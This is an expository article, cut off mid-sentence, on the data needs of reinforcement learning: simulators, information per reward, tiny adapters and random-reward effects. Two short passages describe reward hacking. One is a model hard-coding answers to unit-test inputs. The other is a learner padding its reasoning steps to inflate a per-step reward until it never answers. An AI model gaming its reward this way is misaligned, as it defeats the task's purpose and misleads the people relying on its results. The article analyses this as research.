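# How much experience reinforcement learning needs, in simulators and in the real world

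## How reinforcement learning gets its data, and what a simulator adds

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts so that better-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems and write software.

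Most machine learning starts from a fixed set of examples. In *pretraining*, for instance, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. A reinforcement learner usually has to produce its own data by acting, one attempt at a time, so how much data it can get depends on how hard each attempt is to make. A million attempts are routine when a computer can run and score each one in a fraction of a second, but even a thousand may be impractical when each one requires a robot, a customer or a patient.

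### Fixing a bug by trial and error

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a task in which a language model repairs a faulty program. The task consists of a snapshot of a code repository, a written bug report and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. At every step the model writes down some reasoning and takes an action, such as opening a file, editing a line or running the program, and the environment returns the output. When the model submits its changes, the tests run. The score is 1 if they all pass, both those that failed because of the bug and those that already passed, and 0 otherwise.

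One complete attempt, from bug report to test result, is an *episode*, or rollout. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, whose weights determine the probability of every possible action. The *horizon* is the number of steps in an episode, and it can be long. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 300 turns per bug. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed under the current policy.

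The episode's score is called the *reward*, and here it is a *verifiable reward* because an automatic check computes it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models this way, contrasts such checks with preference tuning, in which a learned model of human preferences replaces the test suite.

### The policy-gradient update

*Policy-gradient* methods make the choices in better-scoring episodes more likely and those in worse-scoring ones less likely. Suppose the current policy makes $G$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ at the same task $x$ and earns rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, with average $\bar{R}$. A basic form of the update to the weights $\theta$ is

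$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the choices in attempt $y_i$. Moving the weights along the gradient of its logarithm makes those choices more likely. The difference $R_i - \bar{R}$, called the *advantage*, determines whether the weights move along that gradient or against it, and how far. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the move.

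With eight attempts at the bug and two successes, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) notes for its version of the update. A sensible file search therefore becomes slightly less likely if the attempt failed because of its last edit. These errors average out only over many episodes.

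Subtracting the average looks as if it might bias the result, and a short derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows why it does not. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and any baseline that does not depend on the action adds nothing on average. (The group average does depend a little on the attempt in question, since it includes that attempt's own score. The effect is only to shrink the update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$, which a larger learning rate undoes.)

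Subtracting the average score removes noise. If seven of eight attempts pass, the raw scores would reinforce the choices in each pass with a weight of 1 and give the failure no weight, so the update would mostly reflect which adequate solutions happened to come up. After subtraction, each pass has a weight of 0.125 and the failure has a weight of −0.875.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used variant, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this gives too much weight to tasks that the policy almost always or almost never solves. With or without the division, the update is zero when all attempts score the same. Eight failures therefore contribute nothing to the update, though they take as much work to produce as any other eight attempts. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling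 and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts", and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes the same problem in formal theorem proving.

The group average also requires eight attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A code repository allows this, but Hou and colleagues observe that many interactive settings allow only one attempt per task. They replace the average with the prediction of a second network, a *value model* or critic, which estimates the expected score. On a standard set of software bugs, their single-attempt method raised a model's success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. Repeated attempts are therefore not essential, but the critic needs data too, and Hou and colleagues found it essential to enlarge its pretraining set.

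### Reusing old episodes

The update above is *on-policy* because it estimates an average over attempts by the current policy. Once the weights change, the old attempts come from an outdated policy. *Off-policy* methods learn from episodes that an older or different policy produced, including human demonstrations. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, goes over each batch of experience a few times and then collects a new one, while off-policy algorithms such as DQN store past steps in a replay buffer, which they keep adding to and learning from.

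Policy-gradient methods can also make limited use of stale episodes, which were collected with an earlier policy. They correct for the difference by multiplying each term in the gradient estimate by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the earlier one. As the two policies diverge, a few very large ratios come to dominate the sum. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes the trade-off as better sample efficiency at the risk of a noisier gradient.

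Long episodes make some staleness hard to avoid, because in systems that train continuously the weights may change several times during a single attempt. Hou and colleagues drop the pieces of text whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.2 to 4 in their coding runs.

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to collect an episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that on-policy learning suits simulation where episodes are easy to collect, and that off-policy learning is often preferable on real robots.

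Two kinds of thrift are in play here. *Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per episode or step of experience; compute efficiency is how much it improves per unit of computation. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange rate between them for a class of off-policy methods on simulated control tasks. The dial they turned was the updates-to-data ratio $\sigma$, the number of weight updates per step of experience. The data needed to reach a given performance $J$ followed

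$$D_J(\sigma) \approx D_J^{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta_J}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_J}$$

where $\beta_J$ and $\alpha_J$ are constants fitted to the runs. More updates per step meant less data and more total computation. The term $D_J^{\min}$ is a floor, an amount of experience for which, on this fit, no quantity of recomputing can substitute.

Raising the ratio carelessly can also make performance worse. *MATCHA* (2026), a study of multi-agent learning, found that low ratios were slightly faster in wall-clock time because the learner trained on fresher data.

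Rybkin and colleagues combine computation and data in one budget, $C + \delta D$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, $D$ is the amount of data, and $\delta$ is the amount of computation treated as equivalent to one unit of data. Much of the practical difference between a board game and a clinic is the size of $\delta$. It is tiny for a board game, so it makes sense to generate fresh episodes and discard them after use, but in a clinic it is so large that almost any amount of computation is worthwhile if it saves an episode.

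### What counts as a simulator

*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a simulator as software that implements an environment's dynamics and in which interactions are "consequence-free". The software records what happens and what reward follows, but the interactions don't affect the real world.

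This property lets the learner run many copies of the environment in parallel. The learner can also reset to any state, such as step 40 of a promising repair, and continue from there. And it can make the same choice in the same state repeatedly to see the range of outcomes.

Under this definition, a simulator doesn't have to be an imitation. The bug-fixing model works in a container, a sealed copy of the repository with everything needed to run it, which executes real code and real tests. The container counts as a simulator because a bad edit there harms nobody and a fresh copy is always available.

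Vandergrift and colleagues then distinguish two purposes for using a simulator, which research papers often conflate. Some researchers want to *solve* the simulator. The makers of AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, wanted the strongest player training could produce, and the games it lost during training used up only computation. Others use a simulator as a proxy for *learning in deployment*, where the engineer does not control the environment's dynamics, there is only one environment, and rewards count during learning. For example, if a controller learns chemical dosing while running a water-treatment plant, every bad dose counts against its performance.

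Success for the Go player is measured by the best policy found and the computation spent, while for the water plant it is closer to the average reward over the whole period of learning, along with sample efficiency. An algorithm that is fast because it runs a thousand copies in parallel can therefore do very well by the Go player's standard and still be useless to the plant.

Many robotics teams train in an accurate simulator and then move the finished policy to the real machine, accepting some loss of performance, called the *sim-to-real gap*.

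*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learners by their access to data. With a simulator, a learner can sample any action in any state, which removes the problem of exploration. An online learner has to reach a state before it can find out what happens there, and an offline learner has only a log of past behaviour. Without a simulator, there can be too few real episodes to learn from.

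Vandergrift and colleagues count all of a company's users together as one environment, even when there are millions of them, so a parallel copy would be a second platform with its own users. This is partly a choice about how to count, and a large platform still collects a great many episodes a day. But it cannot return a user to where she was before a bad answer and try a better one.

### What the real world withholds

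In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) turned a simulator into a real environment without changing the game. Their robot watches Atari games through a camera and works an ordinary joystick. A normal benchmark pauses until the learner moves, but here the game keeps running at 60 frames per second while the system decides. About 165 milliseconds pass between an image and the joystick's response, not counting the time a neural network needs to pick an action. Adding processors does not shorten an hour of play. The hardware also wears out; the motors' plastic gears failed in early tests, and the joystick failed later.

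*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from their own practice. It notes that each physical trial takes robot time and supervision, causes wear, and requires a reset, which may need a person to put the objects back. Practice also changes the conditions for later trials as grippers wear and calibration drifts, and restoring an earlier version of the software does not repair a broken object.

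Researchers report similar problems outside robotics. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that there is "rarely a good simulator" for practical applications, so the agent has to do all its exploring on the live system, within that system's safety limits. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) also lists delays of unknown length before a reward arrives.

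Tuning also uses experience, though less visibly. Before a published training run, researchers usually try many settings of the algorithm and discard the bad ones, along with all the episodes used to test them. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that in deployment, nobody can undo the consequences of a bad setting.

### Reproducing the response and reproducing the verdict

A training environment must respond to each action and score the result. The standard mathematics represents these as two separate functions, a transition rule and a reward function. Sun and colleagues also separated them when they replaced the container with a *learned simulator* (also called a world model), a model trained on real experience to predict what an environment would do. One network predicts what a command would print, and another predicts the test report and the reward.

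Simulating the response to an action and judging the result can differ greatly in difficulty. A computer can reproduce both a proof assistant's response and its verdict exactly. An essay leaves almost nothing to simulate, since the text is all there is, but no program settles whether the essay is good. For a robot's grasp, both the response and the verdict are uncertain. Luo and colleagues note that an automatic success check can miss whatever its sensors do not register, and training may then reinforce a faulty grasp.

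Software tests give an exact result but check only a narrow requirement, whereas *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists efficiency, security and readability among the goals that a reward has to compress into a number. A model that writes code to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers would earn full marks without fixing anything. Raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called *reward hacking*.

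Theoretical work tends to make judging a result look easy. Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function in advance, and remark that this assumption can often be relaxed. The assumption is harmless in their setting, but when the learner is dealing with a user or a patient, finding out whether the result was good may take most of the effort.

Six cases run from *simulable* to *empirical*, ordered by how well a computer can reproduce the environment's behaviour and scoring. In a simulable environment, software reproduces both accurately and with little compute. In an empirical one, the only way to learn an outcome is to act in the world and wait.

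| Environment | What gives the response | What gives the verdict | Another try from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules, exactly | The rules, exactly | Almost free |
| Formal proof | A proof checker, exactly | The same checker | Almost free |
| Code with unit tests | The real program in a container | The tests, exact but partial | Cheap once the container exists |
| Robot arm | Physics; simulators approximate it | Sensors, people or learned detectors, all fallible | Robot time, wear and an imperfect reset |
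| Software user | A person; models imitate one roughly | What the person does or reports, perhaps much later | Impossible with the same person in the same state |
| Patient | A body; disease models are rough | Health, often after months or years | Impossible, and errors can do lasting harm |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Sun and colleagues report that many real repositories never build or run reliably inside a container, so the "code" row includes some cases that are harder to reproduce than a simple robot task. A single job can also belong in several rows, as when a programmer's patch has to pass the tests today and satisfy users next year.

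Problems that fit the same mathematical model can produce data at very different speeds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, lists choosing an online advertisement and choosing a treatment in a clinical trial as applications of the contextual bandit, a model in which the system sees some features, picks an option and receives a reward. An advertiser may find out within seconds whether a visitor clicked, and can show another advertisement to the next visitor, while researchers running a trial may wait months to learn how one patient fared.

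## Counting the information in a reward

Waiting months for one patient's outcome would matter less if the learner could learn a lot from it. The learner usually can't when it receives only a verdict of success or failure. Such a verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. This limit is easy to derive, but its consequences are harder to work out, because language models have improved a lot when trained on rewards that contain almost no information by this measure.

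### One attempt, one bit at most

In information theory, the less likely an event is, the more information we gain by learning that it happened. An event with probability $q$ gives $-\log_2 q$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about 10.

Take a question with one right answer, which the current policy gives with probability $p$, the pass rate. Someone who shows the model the right answer supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits. Someone who only marks the model's own attempt supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits when it passes and $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits when it fails. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

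$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, the answer and the mark each give 1 bit. At 0.01, the answer gives 6.6 bits and the mark only about 0.08, because the attempt was almost certain to fail.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
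| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

On a like-for-like average, the mark never carries more information than the right answer, because anyone who has the answer can also mark the attempt. The mark looks more informative in the bottom two rows because the columns measure different things. The middle column gives the surprise of the right answer alone, while the last column averages over all attempts, including the rare and surprising wrong ones.

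The top rows matter most for a learner that starts from nothing. A language model that picks at random among 100,000 words has a pass rate of 0.00001 on a one-word answer. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of training, as the power laws of pretraining suggest, the model spends about six sevenths of its training up to a pass rate of 0.5 at rates where a mark carries less than half a bit. This is a reason to order tasks from easy to hard, and to train a game player against a copy of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near one half.

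If nobody knows the correct answer, the model has to find it by trying. It succeeds about once in 100 attempts, and each success provides 6.6 bits, for an average of 0.066 bits per attempt. That is most of the 0.08 bits in the table, and the rest comes from ruling out wrong answers. Supervised learning seems to provide much more information in this comparison because a person has already searched for the answer, but nobody has done that search for an untried drug.

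Low pass rates also make the updates noisy. With eight attempts per task and a pass rate of 0.01, all eight fail 92% of the time and produce no update. When one passes, it gets an advantage of +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each, so the update reinforces everything in the passing attempt, whether or not it helped. Even estimating the pass rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 attempts when the rate is 0.5 and about 9,900 when it is 0.01.

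*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured this noise in models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. By its estimate, a reliable update would need at least 30,000 short sequences of robot actions, about six times the 5,120 in each batch. Training still works because the useful part of the updates grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while the noise grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. After 100 steps, the signal-to-noise ratio is ten times what it was after one.

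### Ord's comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the one-bit limit to the training of large language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He counts in *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes one at a time, because the computation in a training run grows with the number of tokens.

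Pretraining gives the model the correct next token at every step. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits for a model that already accounts for how common each token is, and to only a few for one that can use the preceding text. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, a model may write a very long solution before it receives a single reward. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. The model therefore receives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour and a half require a million tokens of output per attempt, so the figure for those would be less than 1 bit per million tokens. A rate of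 3 bits per token is between 30,000 and 3,000,000 times higher.

He checks the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. Counting about 30 bits of storage per parameter gives 3 bits per token, which was close enough to surprise him. The match is probably partly luck. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained models on random sequences, which can be learned only by memorizing them, and found that a small, fully trained network stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 would have stored about 0.4 bits per token, which shrinks the gap by a factor of seven or eight but still leaves it very large.

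Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a learner may absorb much less than either method offers. A graded score could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, because a reward always concerns the task, while much of the internet is irrelevant to anything a user will need.

He also points out that an attempt can yield a full bit only at a 50% pass rate, while many practical uses need a system that succeeds more than 99% of the time. Reaching that reliability requires training at high pass rates, where most attempts provide almost no information, as in the bottom row of the table.

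Ord suggests that reinforcement learning develops deep skill in a narrow range of tasks rather than broad ability, which would explain how reasoning models succeed despite the tiny limit on information from rewards. DeepMind's early game players became superhuman at one game, but training on one Atari game usually made a program worse at learning another. He expects models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to show fewer unplanned abilities. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the bit count, which doesn't measure how widely each bit applies. A habit such as checking an answer before submitting it takes few bits to describe and could help with almost any task.

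Ord's huge ratios also depend on treating computation as the scarce resource. In a clinic or a robotics laboratory, episodes are scarce, and the number of tokens the model writes while deciding hardly matters. The limit on information per episode still applies there, so a thousand patients, each marked only as cured or not, supply at most a thousand bits.

### How small can the update be?

If a training run delivers few bits, a small file should be able to hold everything the model learns from it. Researchers have tested this by limiting how much of the model can change during training.

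Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company, used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$, called the *rank*, sets the adapter's size. At rank 1, the correction to a matrix with thousands of rows and columns is a single column multiplied by a single row. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and a rank-1 adapter for it has about 3 million trainable parameters.

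Schulman's team trained this model by policy gradient on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH, and rewarded correct final answers. They chose Llama over Qwen because the Qwen models' pretraining had included material that improves their mathematics. They tried a range of learning rates for every setting so that poor tuning would not put any adapter at a disadvantage. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the runs. In supervised training, small adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, at a point that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity.

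The bit count predicts this contrast. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits to an adapter with 3 million parameters. By the same count, even the information from the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would fit in a low-rank adapter.

The figure of 320,000 bits is also an overestimate, because attempts at the same problem reveal overlapping information. If each problem has one unknown final answer, then 32 attempts can show at most that one of 32 different answers is right or that none is. That gives 33 possible results, or about 5 bits per problem. On that assumption, the whole run supplied closer to 50,000 bits.

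It may seem odd that an update to billions of weights could contain one bit. Thinking Machines Lab gives a short proof. Write the update from one episode as $G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$, where $S$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the choices made and $\text{Adv}$ is the advantage. Let $R$ be the unknown reward function, $I$ the information that one quantity gives about another, and $h$ the history of training so far. Then

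$$I(G; R \mid h) \le I((S, \text{Adv}); R \mid h) = I(\text{Adv}; R \mid S, h) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

The first step holds because $G$ is computed from $S$ and $\text{Adv}$, and computation cannot add information. The middle step holds because the policy produced $S$ without access to the reward. That leaves only the advantage, which carries a few bits if it takes a few possible values. The reward therefore determines only how far and in which direction the weights move along the long vector $S$, which determines which weights move.

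The middle step suits a mathematics problem that the model solves in one uninterrupted response. In bug-fixing, however, the program's error messages arrive during the episode and may provide a good deal of information about which repair will pass the tests. An update from such an episode could then contain more information than the final reward supplied.

The prediction came true, but this is weaker support for the bit count than it seems. Gernitis (2026), a Stanford course project titled *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested whether rewards with more information need bigger adapters. Gernitis trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with three kinds of reward: one mark per attempt, one score per reasoning step, and one score per token that measured agreement with a larger model. He tried five adapter ranks and full fine-tuning for each kind of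 reward, with three runs per setting, for a total of 54 runs.

Rank 1 did as well as full training every time. It reached 55.0% against 55.3% with a single score per attempt, and 42.7% against 42.0% with per-token scores. Under the bit-counting account, the per-token reward should have needed a larger adapter, so Gernitis concludes that something other than information determines the size required. His runs had only 1,600 attempts each, so even the dense rewards may not have used all of the smallest adapter's capacity, and he tested on only 100 problems. Still, because rank 1 matched full training with both sparse and dense rewards, the result can't show that sparse rewards are the reason it did.

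*Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), which trained small models for 24 hours each, reports some contrary evidence. Two general-purpose models gained reward more steadily at rank 256 than at lower ranks, while a mathematics specialist became unstable at rank 256. An adapter can evidently have room for the information and still learn it slowly. Step size may explain part of the disagreement. In the robot-arm experiments, a rank-4 adapter matched full training once the researchers equalised how far each update moved the policy.

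Those experiments also show that a small adapter finds a different change to the weights from the one full training makes, and that it works about as well. Reducing the change from full training to rank 64 lowered success from 94.1% to 87.0%, which rules out the possibility that full training makes a small change and spreads it thinly over the weights.

### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the most important directions of each frozen weight matrix and combines them with fixed random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$. The correction $\Delta W$ that it adds to $W$ is

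$$\Delta W = U \Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and stay fixed. Training sets only the coefficients $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which every layer of the network can share, so the whole update can consist of a few numbers.

Reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same number of parameters. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%. The training set has 7,500 problems, and during reinforcement learning the model attempted each one four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts. At most one bit per attempt, the reward could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 26-byte update, which can hold only 208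 bits, captured most of the available gain.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn under each method. In supervised training, it learns from worked solutions that contain their author's wording and layout as well as the reasoning, with nothing to mark which parts matter. With rewards, features unrelated to success appear in both good and bad attempts, so their effects cancel over many samples.

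The significance of the 15-point gain depends on the starting point. The same paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another group's evaluation, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters under that group's settings. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from adapting to a particular prompt and answer format. Harder tests show a larger improvement than the 3.6-point difference between those scores. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%.

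The choice of model matters even more. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested tiny adapters on ten models. Reinforcement learning with adapters of four parameters or fewer improved the 7-to-8-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models by at most 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-7B, the most responsive model, improved more, but tiny adapters still gave it only part of the gain from an ordinary one. It gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with four parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with the ordinary adapter, which has 81 million.

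Qwen's pretraining is a likely reason. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that adding the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned the scores to their level without the format. The information needed to recover from a bad format could fit in 26 bytes.

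A learner can search a small space of possible updates with fewer attempts. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with a statistical model that predicts the pass rate for each setting of the few coefficients and picks promising settings to try next. Averaged over four models, this search needed about 2,000 attempts to exceed the accuracy that a policy-gradient method reached with 101,000. The gains were small, about two points, and the search had the advantage of optimising exactly the score used in the comparison. But the fifty-fold difference on the same adapters shows how much the number of attempts needed can depend on the learning method, even when the available information is the same.

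### Why a few bits can go a long way

Language models often improve within tens of reinforcement learning steps, which pessimists about the method have to explain. In Gernitis's runs with a single mark per attempt, 100 steps raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%. The marks on those 1,600 attempts contained at most 1,600 bits. A page or two of pretraining text contains more information than that, yet nobody expects training on two pages to visibly improve a model's mathematics.

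The information in a reward is all about the goal. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict every word of every document, and most of those adjustments have no bearing on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. A thousand rewards may therefore do more to improve the model at one kind of task than a million words of loosely related text.

A few bits can also be enough when the model only has to choose among things it can already do. Ten bits can pick one option out of 1,024. Before training, Gernitis's model solved 30% of problems on the first try when it sampled its answers, and 53.5% within four tries. After training, it solved about 52% on the first try. It had mostly learned to solve reliably the problems it could already solve some of the time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern at the level of single words. The useful changes were sparse and occurred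 where the original model had been uncertain how to continue.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give this distinction a formal basis. They separate *eliciting* an ability that a model already has from *teaching* it one that it lacks, and propose to measure the information that training adds. For $n$ labelled examples,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

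The term $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ measures, in bits, how unexpected the correct label $y_i$ was under the model just before it trained on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average on the same measure over new examples. The sum is large if the model learned slowly and small if it learned immediately. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty when it settles which of several rules applies. The measure needs correct labels, so it does not apply directly to training on rewards, but the same logic explains why a short run can unlock a broad skill.

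This works only if the model already has the skill. A policy that never succeeds gets the same reward every time, so by the proof from Thinking Machines Lab it gains zero bits of information, however long the run. Defenders of reinforcement learning's efficiency accept that their case depends on a strong pretrained model. Game-playing programs that started from random moves needed vast numbers of games.

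Tan and colleagues tested the limiting case by planting secret codes in training data. A small Qwen model practised answering questions about staff records, mixed with questions about codes it had no way to work out. With supervised training, which showed it the codes, the model stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, which only marked its guesses, it stored none, and it never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

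The two-digit codes are more informative because the model did sometimes guess them. It made 1,536 guesses for each of the most frequently repeated codes, and between 0 and 10 were right. A single correct guess identifies the code completely, so a person would need only one to learn it. Ten correct guesses lowered the model's surprisal for the code by only about half a bit, from a starting value of more than 9 bits. The policy-gradient update discarded nearly all the information that the reward provided.

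The same experiment came out differently on three-digit addition, which the model could already do with 77% accuracy before training. Both kinds of training raised its accuracy to about 94%. Supervised training stored roughly 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored roughly 57. So a learner that receives only marks can still memorise answers, provided it produces them often.

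The pass rate alone does not show whether a model can learn a skill. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the open model OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct marks, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. If every problem had a 3.5% pass rate, each attempt would have supplied about 0.22 bits in both cases, so the formula does not predict the difference.

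The same team also trained on rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about correctness. Early versions of OLMo didn't respond. Later ones, whose pretraining had moved on to more task-focused material, sometimes improved a lot. In one comparison, an earlier and a later version each trained 16 times on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier version gained 0.6. When the attempts came from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9.

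Individual runs went much higher, from 13.5% to as much as 80%. Choosing the best of 16 runs by their test scores introduces up to 4 bits of information about correctness, so the averages, which are still above zero, are safer evidence. *Checking the Checkers* reports an even larger effect for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from true ones, though Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Memorised test problems may explain part of the Qwen result but can't explain gains on freshly generated arithmetic.

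A model can improve even when its rewards are random and carry no information about the task. Training changes the model whatever the rewards are, and if the model already leans towards a good method, a random change will sometimes strengthen that tendency. A pretrained model's quick improvement on a new task therefore does not by itself show that it learned anything from the outcomes.

### From bits to a number of episodes

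The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail scoring of a whole episode. A score with four possible grades carries up to 2 bits, and a separate pass-or-fail mark on each of 100 steps carries up to 100 bits. Thinking Machines Lab states that one bit per episode "isn't a fundamental property of RL", since a learner can also train itself to predict what it observes. A robot that drops a cup scores zero, but its camera has recorded where the grip slipped. Similarly, a clinical trial patient who isn't cured still provides months of blood test results. Where episodes are scarce, the most useful lesson from this count is probably that an algorithm that learns only from the final score wastes most of the information in each episode.

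A reward that carries more information does not always produce a larger gain. In Gernitis's comparison, the per-token reward carried by far the most information but produced a smaller gain than the single mark, about 43% against 52%. It measured resemblance to another model, which is only loosely related to correctness. The per-step reward did worse still. It came from a network that judged whether each step looked plausible, and the learner learned to get more reward by writing more steps. Eventually the learner wrote steps until it ran out of space, never gave an answer, and scored close to zero.

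For a known kind of feedback, the count does give a minimum number of episodes. Picking out one policy from $N$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so at a pass rate of $p$ the learner needs at least about

$$n \ge \frac{\log_2 N}{H(p)}$$

attempts. For a million candidates that means about 20 attempts if the pass rate stays near 0.5, and about 250 if it stays near 0.01. No algorithm that learns only from the marks can reliably do better.

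A learner can do far worse. The eight-digit codes in Tan and colleagues' experiment contain 26.4 bits each, so 27 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify one, starting with whether it is above 50 million and then, if so, whether it is above 75 million. A learner that can only guess whole codes has to try nearly 90 million possibilities one at a time, and will need about 45 million guesses on average. Both learners need the same information, but the number of episodes depends on which questions the learner can ask and whether it can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

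## Theorems on how many episodes are needed, with and without a simulator

A single try shows whether a guess at an eight-digit code is right, but most policies succeed only some of the time. To find out whether a change to such a policy helped, a developer has to run the old and new versions many times and compare their success rates. That comparison alone can take thousands of episodes, even without considering learning theory.

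### Telling 52% from 50%

Suppose the old policy succeeds in 50% of episodes and the new one in 52%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the real one (the power). If the two success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

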